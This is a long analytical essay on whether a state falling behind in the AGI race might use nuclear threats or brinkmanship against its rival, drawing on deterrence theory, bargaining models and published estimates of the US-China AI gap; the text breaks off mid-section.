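# Would a state losing the AI race use nuclear threats to stop its rival?

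## What does a reader need to know about nuclear deterrence and the AI race?

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. It has limited the conduct of the great powers since the early Cold War, because a state that can devastate its enemy even after being struck first is very hard to coerce on anything it considers vital. Companies in the United States and China are now racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Some of the people who run these companies expect AGI to be followed by superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The race could affect nuclear deterrence because good enough AI might let its owner find, disable or shoot down a rival's nuclear weapons.

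Most writers who take up that possibility worry about the leading state, meaning the one closer to AGI. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes a country that reaches AGI alone and is tempted to attack the others before they catch up. The danger from the lagging state, the leading state's nuclear-armed rival, is less familiar. The lagging state's arsenal works today but may not in some years, so its leaders could try to use it while it still works. They could threaten nuclear war unless the leading state stops pursuing AGI, or escalate early in a crisis over something else. Whether they would have good reason to do either depends on bargaining as much as on technology.

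### How an arsenal survives an attack

Deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A counterforce attack targets the enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. If it leaves the victim unable to retaliate effectively, it is a disarming strike. Nikita Lalwani, a former technology director at the White House, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed how an attacker might prevent retaliation in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes research and podcasts on global risks. Lalwani said an attacker can destroy the weapons, stop the order to fire them, or intercept the missiles in flight. A real attempt would probably combine all three, and the attacker would face a different task for each part of the arsenal.

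Silos are the easiest part of a nuclear arsenal to locate because they cannot move and satellites can photograph them during construction. Each silo is a hardened underground shaft that holds one missile. To destroy all the missiles, an attacker has to hit every silo with at least one accurate warhead before the missile inside launches.

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks. Crews hide these mobile launchers under netting, under bridges and in tunnels, and can move them in short bursts at night or under cloud. An attacker would have to locate all of them, at least roughly, deep inside hostile territory and within minutes or hours. Winter-Levy said that in most of the unclassified modelling, the attacker bombards the area around a suspected launcher with nuclear warheads. The size of that area determines how many warheads the attack requires and whether the attacker has enough.

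Missile submarines are even harder to find. They patrol tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so a strike that misses even one has failed. How well submarines can hide has varied with time and place, though. Winter-Levy noted that the US Navy was rather good at tracking Soviet submarines between the 1960s and the 1980s, because they were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic.

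Weapons that survive a first strike are of little use without an order to fire. The American command system consists of more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, radio links and command posts on the ground and in the air. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres down, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. A disarming strike would have to cut every route from the leadership to the launch crews at roughly the same moment, and even that might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which the commander would open after concluding that a nuclear strike had destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system named Perimeter for the same situation. Horowitz (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that, according to most accounts, Perimeter would detect a nuclear attack,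 query the General Staff and, if no answer came, pass launch authority to local commanders. Experts disagree about whether it ever entered full service.

Warning sensors protect the rest of a nuclear arsenal by giving leaders time to respond before missiles land. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a launch, and ground radars track the missiles. A land-based missile takes roughly 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. A government that trusts its sensors can adopt launch on warning, which means firing its own missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the incoming missiles land. Even vulnerable silos then deter, because an attacker would have to blind the sensors or strike before leaders can decide. But launch on warning also makes it possible for a false alarm to start a war. In 1983 the Soviet warning system falsely indicated an American attack, and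 war may have been avoided only because the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction instead.

Missile defence would have to stop whatever gets through all this. Its targets would be moving at 20 times the speed of sound, mixed with decoys that often cost much less than the interceptors.

A disarming strike is demanding because even a small chance of missing each launcher adds up. Suppose a state has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. At 99.9 per cent for each launcher, it rises to about 90 per cent, which still leaves a one in ten chance of nuclear retaliation. These figures would change if the outcomes were linked, since a single intrusion into the command network might disable many launchers and a single unforeseen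 error might spare many. The attacker also cannot rehearse against the real targets, because a rehearsal could look like the start of a war.

Horowitz argues that the more confident a nuclear state is in its second-strike capability, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI in its nuclear forces. A government that loses this confidence may therefore behave differently long before anyone can disarm it.

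### Threats, promises and strikes

A quarrel between neighbours shows how the main kinds of threat differ. Suppose a man plans an extension that will darken his neighbour's kitchen. Before he starts, she tells him that she will sue if he builds. This is deterrence in its general sense, a threat meant to stop a rival from starting something, and it works if he never builds. Once the walls are going up, she has to tell him to pull them down or face a suit. This is compellence, a threat meant to make a rival stop or undo something it is already doing. Giving way is now harder for him, because he would lose the money he has spent and the whole street would see him back down.

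Coercion means getting one's way by threats, and it includes both deterrence and compellence. In both cases he also needs assurance, the promise implied in every coercive threat that a rival who complies won't be punished anyway. If he expects her to sue even after he takes down the walls, he may as well keep building.

American and Chinese laboratories are already working on AGI, so demanding that a rival halt its programme is compellence. Warning a rival against a particular future step, such as using AGI to hunt missile submarines, would be deterrence. The neighbour can also carry out her threat with little harm to herself, whereas a state that starts a nuclear war with a nuclear-armed rival invites its own destruction. A nuclear state may instead turn to brinkmanship, pressing its rival by raising a risk of war that neither side fully controls. Winter-Levy describes such contests as a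 "balance of nerves", in which the stakes and the willingness to run risks matter more than relative strength.

Discussions of escalation often fail to distinguish nuclear threats from limited nuclear use. A state may threaten without firing any weapons, by giving a speech, raising its alert level, or changing its declaratory doctrine, which is what it says publicly about when it would use nuclear weapons. Limited nuclear use means firing one or a few weapons, perhaps at a remote military target, and holding the rest back to pressure the other side to stop. That would break the nuclear taboo, the shared belief that using nuclear weapons is unacceptable whatever the military gain.

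A state strikes pre-emptively when it thinks an enemy will attack within hours or days. It strikes preventively when no enemy attack is imminent but it wants to avoid a worse position later. A lagging state that bombed a rival's data centres because AGI might let the rival disarm it in three years would be acting preventively, whether it used conventional or nuclear weapons.

The literature does not consistently distinguish pre-emption from prevention. Goldstein and Salib describe the AGI power as attacking "preemptively" to forestall its rivals' progress, which is prevention in the sense used here, and Horowitz uses both words in a single account of strategic stability. The difference matters for a lagging state because pre-emption requires evidence of an imminent missile launch, while prevention requires only a forecast, and forecasts about AI are unusually uncertain.

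Instead of nuclear coercion, a lagging state can protect its deterrent by building more forces, hiding them better or making them faster to react. It can also sabotage its rival's AI development. Under a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would deter bids for AI dominance by threatening such sabotage.

### Where the three powers stand at the end of 2026

Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimates that Russia had about 4,400 usable warheads in January 2026 and China about 620. The United States and Russia together hold around 83 per cent of the world's 9,745 usable warheads, so the United States has about 3,700. Figures above 5,000 for each country, such as those in TRT World's *Nuclear warhead deployments on the rise*, include retired warheads awaiting dismantling.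 All these numbers are somewhat uncertain. US Strategic Command puts the Russian stockpile at 4,600, and New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia declared their strategic deployments, expired in February 2026.

The forces also differ in readiness. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads worldwide are on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. China is thought to store the vast majority of its warheads apart from their launchers, though Kristensen and Korda think perhaps up to 34 are with operational forces. China's early-warning system is still under development.

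The distance between countries in AI is harder to measure. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into one capabilities index and measures how long Chinese models take to match an American model's score. Since 2023, the highest-scoring model has always been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The comparison only covers models up to December 2025.

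Later estimates are similar and suggest that China's publicly released models are roughly six to eight months behind the frontier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) cited an Epoch estimate of six to seven months between China's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives the same range, but it relies on Epoch's work and so is not an independent check.

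Some accounts put the United States and China nearly level in AI. In April, Caixin Global (2026) cited Stanford University's AI Index as finding that 2.7 per cent separated the best American and Chinese models. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference at around 3 per cent in October. A small percentage gap can still mean a lag of many months. On Epoch's index, DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.6, about 6 per cent below the 154.0 scored by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released a month earlier. OpenAI's o3 had already scored 146.8 in April 2025, more than seven months before DeepSeek-V3.2 was released.

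The size of an AI lead also depends on the task used to measure it. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared after Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat leading American models at front-end coding, which is building what users see on a website. British and American government testers then tried the same model on cyberattacks. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, against 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. The cyber result is more relevant to a government worried about its nuclear command network.

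Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have lagged the best closed models by four months on average. This figure is often mistaken for the gap between the United States and China, but it compares open models with closed ones. American companies release open models too, and some Chinese models are closed. Because many of the strongest open models are Chinese, the figure gives some reason to suspect that China's lag shortened in 2026, but it doesn't measure that lag.

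Public releases may also hide part of the American lead. A ChinaTalk article adds two months to the gap because American laboratories often keep their most capable models internal for months, while Chinese ones tend to release theirs quickly. The same article cites an estimate by IFP, an American think tank, that the top US laboratories have about 16 times the computing power of their Chinese counterparts. That advantage alone should yield a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that Chinese laboratories recover about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If American companies blocked distillation, China could fall further behind without slowing its own work. None of these comparisons covers Russia, which has about seven times as many warheads as China and no model near the frontier.

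## Why might a state that is behind in AI threaten nuclear war?

Russia and China can each devastate the United States today, however far they trail it in AI. The argument that one of them might threaten nuclear war over AGI starts from the possibility that it will lose this ability. It would then face a slower form of what strategists have long called the "use it or lose it" problem, in which a state has minutes to decide whether to fire weapons that an enemy may be about to destroy. A state behind in AI would have years to decide, and it would stand to lose its arsenal's power to deter rather than the weapons themselves.

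A state that is behind in AI might threaten nuclear war because its leaders expect AGI to let their rival destroy or block most of their nuclear force some years from now. They would then have no good way to resist the rival's demands, and perhaps no good way to respond to an attack. The rival could promise not to exploit its advantage, but they could not enforce that promise without a deterrent. They would therefore be in a stronger position now than later, so if they are ever going to use their nuclear weapons to stop the rival's AGI programme, they should do so while the arsenal still works.

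This argument implies that the lagging state's leaders should take more risk now than they otherwise would, by threatening nuclear war or by escalating sooner in a crisis. It doesn't imply that they should launch a nuclear attack on the United States today, which would bring on the destruction they want to avoid. The forecast about AGI may also be wrong, or the lagging state may be able to repair its deterrent or catch up in AI. Even if the forecast is right, acting now may be worse than waiting, because the threat may fail or may start a nuclear war.

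### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so political scientists ask why states ever fight instead of striking a deal. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Strongland, which has an 80 per cent chance of beating Weakville. Both would do better if Weakville handed over 80 per cent of the expected spoils without a fight. Such a deal can fail because each side has private information about its own strength and a motive to misstate it, so they disagree about who would win. It can also fail because one side cannot bind itself to the terms, which is called a commitment problem.

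James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, made the commitment problem a standard explanation of war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). A rising state would like to assure a declining one that it won't exploit its advantage later. But once it is stronger, it can demand new terms, and no higher authority will hold it to the old ones. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell traced this problem to large, rapid shifts in power.

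Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. Today each has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war, and each would suffer losses of 20 by fighting. Fighting is then worth 30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than 30. Next year, however, one state's chance of winning will rise to 90 per cent. Fighting will then be worth minus 10 to the declining state, which would accept almost nothing rather than fight. The rising state can promise today to leave it 40 next year, but the declining state can't rely on that promise, because by then it would have to agree even if offered nothing. The declining state therefore fights now, which is worth 30, rather than wait and get roughly zero. If power shifted slowly, the rising state could hand over enough in the meantime to make waiting worthwhile.

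If nuclear weapons raise each side's loss from war in this example from 20 to 1,000, fighting now is worth minus 950, and the declining state would rather give up the whole prize. The commitment problem therefore can't by itself explain a deliberate nuclear war. But a 1 per cent risk of that war is an expected loss of only about 10, so a threat that creates a small risk may look worthwhile even when war does not. Fearon returns to this in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND. He compares an intense crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more nuclear risk. A weaker state that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one.

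People in the leading state have also given its rivals reasons to distrust it. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, note that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", leading to an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union broke up. A Russian or Chinese official who reads that phrase could reasonably doubt a later promise of restraint from Washington, even though Amodei does not speak for the government.

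### Could an AI lead disarm a nuclear power?

Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that a disarming strike has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. Pimpale thinks AI-assisted research could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s. Pimpale adds that the attacker's leaders would have to overcome the nuclear taboo as well as the military obstacles.

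The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is the cost of neutralising a weapon relative to the cost of building it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the side building missiles has the advantage. Pimpale considers the reverse case, in which a leading state builds interceptors for $100,000 each while its rival, without comparable AI, still pays $1 million per missile. Building more missiles would then no longer help the rival.

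Pimpale describes systems the leading state might buy to find and destroy its rival's nuclear weapons. Radar satellites can detect the wake of a moving submarine in certain conditions, and satellites with lasers could find even a stationary one within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones would then have to follow it, because satellites would detect it only occasionally. The same radar satellites could locate mobile launchers, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would target surviving missiles. More accurate warheads could also be much smaller, so a strike might kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions, which Pimpale thinks would weaken the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

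Missile defence makes the strike itself less demanding, because an attacker that could never find every launcher might still intercept the missiles that survive. In the earlier example of 100 launchers, a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one gave the attacker only about a 37 per cent chance of avoiding all retaliation. If each launcher carries one missile and interceptors stop nine in ten of the surviving missiles, that chance rises to about 90 per cent.

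Pimpale's own figures suggest that the savings would be harder to achieve than the headline estimate implies. The figures come from the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and 21 to 22 per cent on administration. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes on making and delivering what they sell. If AI made all the research and administration free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold saving, production would also have to become between two-thirds and four-fifths cheaper. That is conceivable, since production includes engineering work and overpriced components. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 but contain parts worth a few thousand. But the interceptor example requires a hundredfold fall in price. After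 a tenfold fall, the interceptor and the missile would each cost $1 million.

The comparison also assumes that the lagging state's costs stay the same. Most recent estimates put China roughly six to eight months behind, and satellite constellations and interceptor fleets take years to build. If that lag persisted, Chinese engineers would have the same tools long before the United States finished building these systems. Pimpale's scenario therefore requires a much wider gap, or progress so fast that a few months are decisive. Katzke and Futerman similarly say that a first developer would gain a decisive advantage only if military capability increased very suddenly, since rivals could keep up with gradual improvement.

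People who want the United States to race assume that such a leap is coming. Katzke and Futerman adopt that premise and argue that it makes racing dangerous. If superintelligence would break nuclear deterrence, nuclear-armed rivals have a rational motive to stop it by force. The paper is evidence about what follows from fear of such a leap, but it doesn't try to show that the fear is correct.

Fearon's chapter gives several reasons to doubt that AI could make an attacker confident in a disarming strike. Such a strike consists of many thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can test together in advance. Better AI would improve many of the steps, but Fearon can't see how it could reliably estimate the chance that all of them would work. Some of the information an attacker needs may also not exist yet. If a commander picks a route by tossing a coin in a private room, no amount of intelligence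 will reveal the route beforehand. Fearon also cites a stronger claim from Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which argues that merging the data from all the attacker's sensors may be computationally intractable, even for quantum computers, and that decoys can make the task as hard as the defender likes.

Fearon lists many countermeasures that a state could adopt without AGI. It could isolate its command networks more thoroughly from outside connections and send orders in codes printed on paper. If the oceans became transparent, it could put missile submarines in a large lake, such as Baikal in Russia or Qinghai in China. If missile defence became nearly perfect, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the rival's territory, as traffickers smuggle drugs. A cyberattack on the state's command system would probably work only for a while, so the rival would still have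 to destroy the state's weapons or overthrow its government.

Some of these measures are alarming, and Fearon accepts that a scramble to restore deterrence could be dangerous. He also concedes that he has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who control the weapons, though he thinks such powers are fanciful. His argument about a deliberate attack is still stronger than Pimpale's. Cheaper satellites and interceptors would make the leading state more capable, but its president would not know whether their first real use would succeed. The obstacles that Lalwani and Winter-Levy described support the same conclusion.

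Because the leading state can't test its strike, neither side can be sure whether the strike would succeed. That uncertainty gives the leading state a reason for restraint, but the lagging state still has reason to fear the strike.

### A mistaken fear can still be dangerous

Karl Mueller of RAND, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on what it can do. A government that expects to lose its deterrent has the same motive to act whether or not it is right. Mueller gives the example of Japan in 1941, whose leaders started a disastrous war because the alternative looked worse.

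False beliefs about AI would also be hard to correct. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A government also might not know that a hacker had compromised its command network. Two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about which of them was ahead. Sarah Kreps, also in the RAND collection, thinks the long, ambiguous period before AGI is riskier than AGI's arrival.

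Rendall and colleagues see several reasons to doubt that a state would start a preventive war over AI. Superintelligence remains theoretical, so policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and they think a government might do the same to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself at an accelerating rate.

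The doubt about science fiction is the weakest of these. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a rival government that hears this from an American president doesn't need its own theory of superintelligence to fear losing. The doubt about attacking a nuclear power is more substantial, but it applies less to threats than to attacks, since a government that would never bomb an American data centre might still raise its nuclear alert level in protest.

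Katzke and Futerman suggest that a lagging state might go beyond threats. Its leaders might judge that a limited attack, by cyber, conventional or even tactical nuclear weapons, would remove the rival's lead without provoking full retaliation, and they might prefer that gamble to permanent insecurity. Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues in which the runners-up regularly turned to direct military conflict. The game is weak evidence about real leaders because it assumed that transformative AI was arriving and its players' decisions put no lives at risk.

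A mistaken fear does more damage when leaders have less time to examine it. In peacetime they can commission studies, spy on the rival and build more missiles. In a crisis over Taiwan, where much of the world's advanced chip production is located, they might have only hours. Fearon considers a deliberate first strike unlikely and expects more danger from fear on both sides during an intense crisis. A lagging state that had worried for years about its deterrent would enter such a crisis more inclined to escalate early, whether or not the worry was justified.

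### What makes a preventive attack more likely

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), examines when states might attack to stop a rival's lead in AGI or preserve their own. It applies a framework of variables to three scenarios. In *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) quotes the variables from a later version of the study: the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of preventive action, its cost, and how inevitable conflict seems.

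The study finds that preventive attack is most likely if leaders think AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever develops it first. Slow adoption lowers the risk because rivals expect to catch up. But a rival's economic growth alone should frighten a nuclear-armed state less than this suggests. Fearon observes that the American economy dwarfs North Korea's, yet the United States still can't safely invade. A lagging nuclear power should worry most about losing its ability to retaliate.

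If AGI requires a few enormous data centres, an attack that destroyed them might delay it for a long time, so the RAND study recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant sites. A nuclear threat, by contrast, works only if the other government chooses to comply, and the lagging state would then have to check that the programme had really stopped.

The biggest apparent advantage of a threat over an attack is its lower risk. A bombing raid on a nuclear power immediately exposes the attacker to retaliation, while a threat carries little risk unless the crisis escalates. Leaders can therefore choose a threat more easily, but the other side is also more likely to dismiss it.

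A state that is behind in AI might threaten nuclear war if it sees either war or a stronger rival's demands as inevitable. It has more reason to gamble if it expects the leader to attack its territory, overthrow its government or dictate its foreign policy than if it expects the leader to use AGI mainly to get rich.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve an AGI monopoly than to prevent one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the later version, reports the same finding. This counts against the use-it-or-lose-it argument, because it implies that the leading state is more likely to attack. But the study assesses attacks, and a government unwilling to attack may still threaten to. A lagging state that accepted the finding would also have more reason to worry about what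 happens after its rival reaches AGI.

### A worked example

Let p be the chance that the rival gains a disarming capability and exploits it, and L the lagging state's loss if that happens. If the lagging state waits, its expected loss is pL. Nobody has measured p or L, so any values given to them are illustrative.

Now suppose it threatens nuclear war. With probability c the threat succeeds and the danger disappears. With probability w the threat causes a war, which costs W. Otherwise the rival ignores the threat and the original danger remains. The expected loss is then wW + (1 − c − w)pL. Threatening beats waiting if this is smaller than pL, which simplifies to:

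p > wW / ((c + w)L)

Let c = 0.2, w = 0.05, W = 100 and L = 80. The right-hand side is 5 divided by 20, so the threat is worthwhile only if p is above 0.25. If the threat is half as likely to succeed, p must be above about 0.42. Each later row of the table changes one number from the first row, and W stays at 100.

| Chance of success (c) | Chance of war (w) | Loss if disarmed (L) | p must exceed |
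|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 80 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 80 | 0.42 |
| 0.20 | 0.01 | 80 | 0.06 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 40 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 20 | 1.00 |

The third row makes threats look easy to justify, but a state probably can't lower the risk of war to 1 per cent and keep the same chance of success, because a threat that plainly carries little risk gives the rival little reason to comply. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by w turns the bar into (W/L) / (1 + c/w), so for a given W and L it depends only on the ratio of c to w. If c and w fall by the same proportion, the bar doesn't change.

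The last two rows concern how bad it would be to lose the deterrent. If the rival would use its advantage to destroy the lagging state, L is close to W and threats are easier to justify. If the rival would only bargain harder over trade or disputed islands, L may be so low that no forecast about AI justifies a nuclear threat.

The value of p is the chance that the rival will gain a disarming capability multiplied by the chance that it would then exploit it. If leaders put these at 40 and 50 per cent, p is 0.20. That is below the threshold in the first row, even though a 40 per cent chance of the rival gaining the capability sounds alarming. Fearon would put both figures low, whereas Pimpale's argument mainly supports a higher figure for the first.

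In some respects, the model overstates the case for threats. It assumes that a successful threat removes the danger completely and that a failed one leaves it unchanged. But the leading state might comply for a year and then resume in secret, or respond to the threat by speeding up. It might also conclude that it should disarm a rival willing to threaten nuclear war.

### Threatening compared with hedging

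A threat should be compared with hedging rather than with doing nothing, because any nuclear power that feared for its deterrent would build more weapons, hide them better or make them faster to fire. Hedging lowers p without requiring anything from the rival.

If p is 0.40 and the first row's other numbers stay the same, waiting has an expected loss of 32 and threatening has one of 29, so a leader who considered only these two options would threaten. A hedging programme that costs 2 and halves p to 0.20 would reduce the total expected loss to 18. The programme would still be better than threatening if it lowered p to anything below about 0.34. Once hedging has lowered p to 0.20, adding a threat would increase the expected loss, because p is below the threshold of 0.25.

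Hedges carry risks too. A state that adopts launch on warning may start a war because of a false alarm, and Fearon's smuggled bombs would be terrifying if anyone discovered them. In this example, though, the threat would be the better choice only if the hedge added more than ten percentage points to the chance of nuclear war.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend a related approach for the United States, in which it would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare counters to rivals' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. A lagging state could follow the same reasoning, and it may have a good deal of time. Mueller doesn't expect AGI before the 2030s and assumes that militaries will need more than a few years after that to integrate it. A lagging state could also try to sabotage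 its rival's AI programme or steal its results. Theft would narrow the gap, while sabotage would only slow the leader.

The dispute over disarmament is therefore largely about whether hedging works. The decoys, lakes and paper codes that Fearon lists are all hedges, and if he is right, the lagging state can keep its deterrent and has no deadline. Pimpale accepts that building more weapons would help in the short term, because the leader would have to enlarge its own forces to match. But a leader with much better AI could eventually counter each new silo for less than the silo cost to build. If the same programme only reduced p from 0.40 to 0.38, its total cost would be 32.4, slightly worse than waiting and clearly worse than threatening.

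A lagging state has the most reason to threaten nuclear war once it sees that its hedges have failed, but by then its arsenal is weaker and the rival has less reason to give in. Leaders who expect this could threaten early, before they know whether hedging would have been enough.

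## How can a threat of mutual destruction be made believable?

Suppose Russia's president announces that he will launch his nuclear missiles unless the United States closes its AGI laboratories within 30 days. If the laboratories are still open on the 31st day, he can let the deadline pass, which is humiliating and may leave Russia weaker in a few years, or he can start a war that will destroy Russia the same day. Nearly any leader would let the deadline pass. American officials can work this out as soon as he makes the threat, so they have little reason to comply.

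A threat to start a nuclear war over a rival's research programme is harder to believe than a threat to retaliate for a nuclear attack, because the lagging state still has everything to lose. A country that has already lost its cities has much less to lose by firing. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, treats the credibility of such threats as the central problem of nuclear deterrence theory. When two states both have second-strike capability, each can do the other more harm in a war than any prize is worth. If either could convincingly threaten to do so, the other would back down. But carrying out the threat would be suicidal, so it is not obvious why the two arsenals don't cancel out.

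### A threat that leaves something to chance

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) argued in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, that a leader who can't convincingly threaten to start a war on purpose can still keep raising the risk of an unintended one until the rival gives way. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance", and it is the basis of brinkmanship.

Schelling illustrates this with a man and a woman in a rowing boat. If he threatens to drown them both unless she rows, she won't believe him. If he starts rocking the boat, she has a reason to row, even though she knows he doesn't want to drown. Schelling also compares the brink to a slope that gets steeper as a climber goes down. The climber may slip despite his best efforts and drag down the companion roped to him. Standing at the edge of a cliff wouldn't frighten the companion, because the climber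 could decide not to jump.

A nuclear crisis resembles the slope because governments don't fully control what they do in one. Sensors give false alarms, messages get lost, and officers with delegated authority may decide differently than their president would. Even a calm government's decision may depend on who is in the room and which studies its staff have finished. Powell notes that Schelling's argument was mainly theoretical, and that later research on nuclear accidents and command systems did much to show that events really could get out of control.

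Schelling points out that a government can't raise the risk of war just by announcing that it was 2 per cent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 per cent ready today. It has to do something that leaves everyone less sure of keeping control, such as putting missiles on alert or sending troops into a disputed area. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* models a conventional fight over a disputed asset, where the fight might accidentally become a nuclear exchange. Russia or China couldn't fight that kind of battle over a data centre in Virginia, so it would probably have to create the danger somewhere else, for example around Taiwan, and tie it to a demand about AI. It would also have to decide how much force to use. In a later model, Powell includes a trade-off between military power and risk, and finds that a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have the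 greater resolve.

A threat of mutual destruction is harder to make believable when it is meant to compel a rival rather than deter it. A state that wants to deter can wait for its rival to move, but a state that wants to compel usually has to start the harm itself and continue it until the rival complies. It can't start a catastrophe that is certain to destroy both sides, but it may be able to start a small risk of one. Schelling imagines a box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and sets off a total war if it lands on the wrong number. The owner shows the rival that nobody can switch the box off until the rival complies. The daily chance of war has to be small because even a rival that gives in at once needs time to comply, and war might break out first.

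Schelling distinguishes this from keeping a rival guessing about one's intentions. If a leader says that he may or may not retaliate, depending on what suits him at the time, the rival can guess that retaliation won't suit him. The leader doesn't have to seem irrational either, since brinkmanship can work between leaders who each know that the other is sane. But both must believe that events could get out of their control, because a leader who felt sure of always being able to stop in time would have no reason to give way. A contributor to a policy roundtable published by RJISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, observes that the strategy depends on assuming a strong possibility of inadvertent war.

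### How much risk a leader will accept

Powell turns Schelling's idea into a formula. A state's critical risk, which Powell calls its resolve, is the highest risk of nuclear war it would run if it were sure to win by doing so. Let r be the risk. The value of holding on is then (1 − r) times the value of winning, plus r times the value of war. The state should hold on as long as this total is at least as high as the value of yielding. Solving for r gives:

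critical risk = (value of winning − value of yielding) / (value of winning − value of war)

As an illustration, suppose a leader values winning at 10, yielding at 0 and war at −100. His critical risk is 10 divided by 110, or about 9 per cent. If yielding would let the rival overtake his country, he might value it at −20, which raises the critical risk to 30 divided by 110, or about 27 per cent. If war were worth −1,000, the two results would fall to about 1 and 3 per cent, but the leader who feared being overtaken would still accept three times as much risk.

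In Powell's model, no crisis occurs if both governments know whose critical risk is higher. The less resolute state knows it would lose, so it gives way before either runs any risk. Crises happen when the states don't know which is more resolute and each thinks it will probably outlast the other. As the crisis goes on, each learns that the other is more resolute than it had thought, until one quits or a war begins.

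Powell, like Fearon after him, describes brinkmanship as a kind of auction, in which states bid by raising the risk of mutual destruction. In Powell's analysis, both states run the risk that has built up by the time one drops out, so the loser takes the same risk as the winner but gains nothing. A state that expects to lose therefore does best not to bid.

Leaders in the model also stop well short of their critical risk. In one of Powell's examples, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's critical risk is 10 per cent or less. A state whose own critical risk is 10 per cent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent. The critical-risk formula assumes that the state is sure to win if it holds on, but in a real crisis holding on a little longer only makes the rival somewhat more likely to quit.

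### When both sides fear coming second

The formula seems at first to favour the lagging state. Suppose American leaders see a halt to AGI development as a missed opportunity, worth 0, while Chinese leaders see American AGI as the end of their deterrent, worth −20. The American critical risk would then be 9 per cent and the Chinese one 27 per cent. If both governments knew these figures, the United States would halt development.

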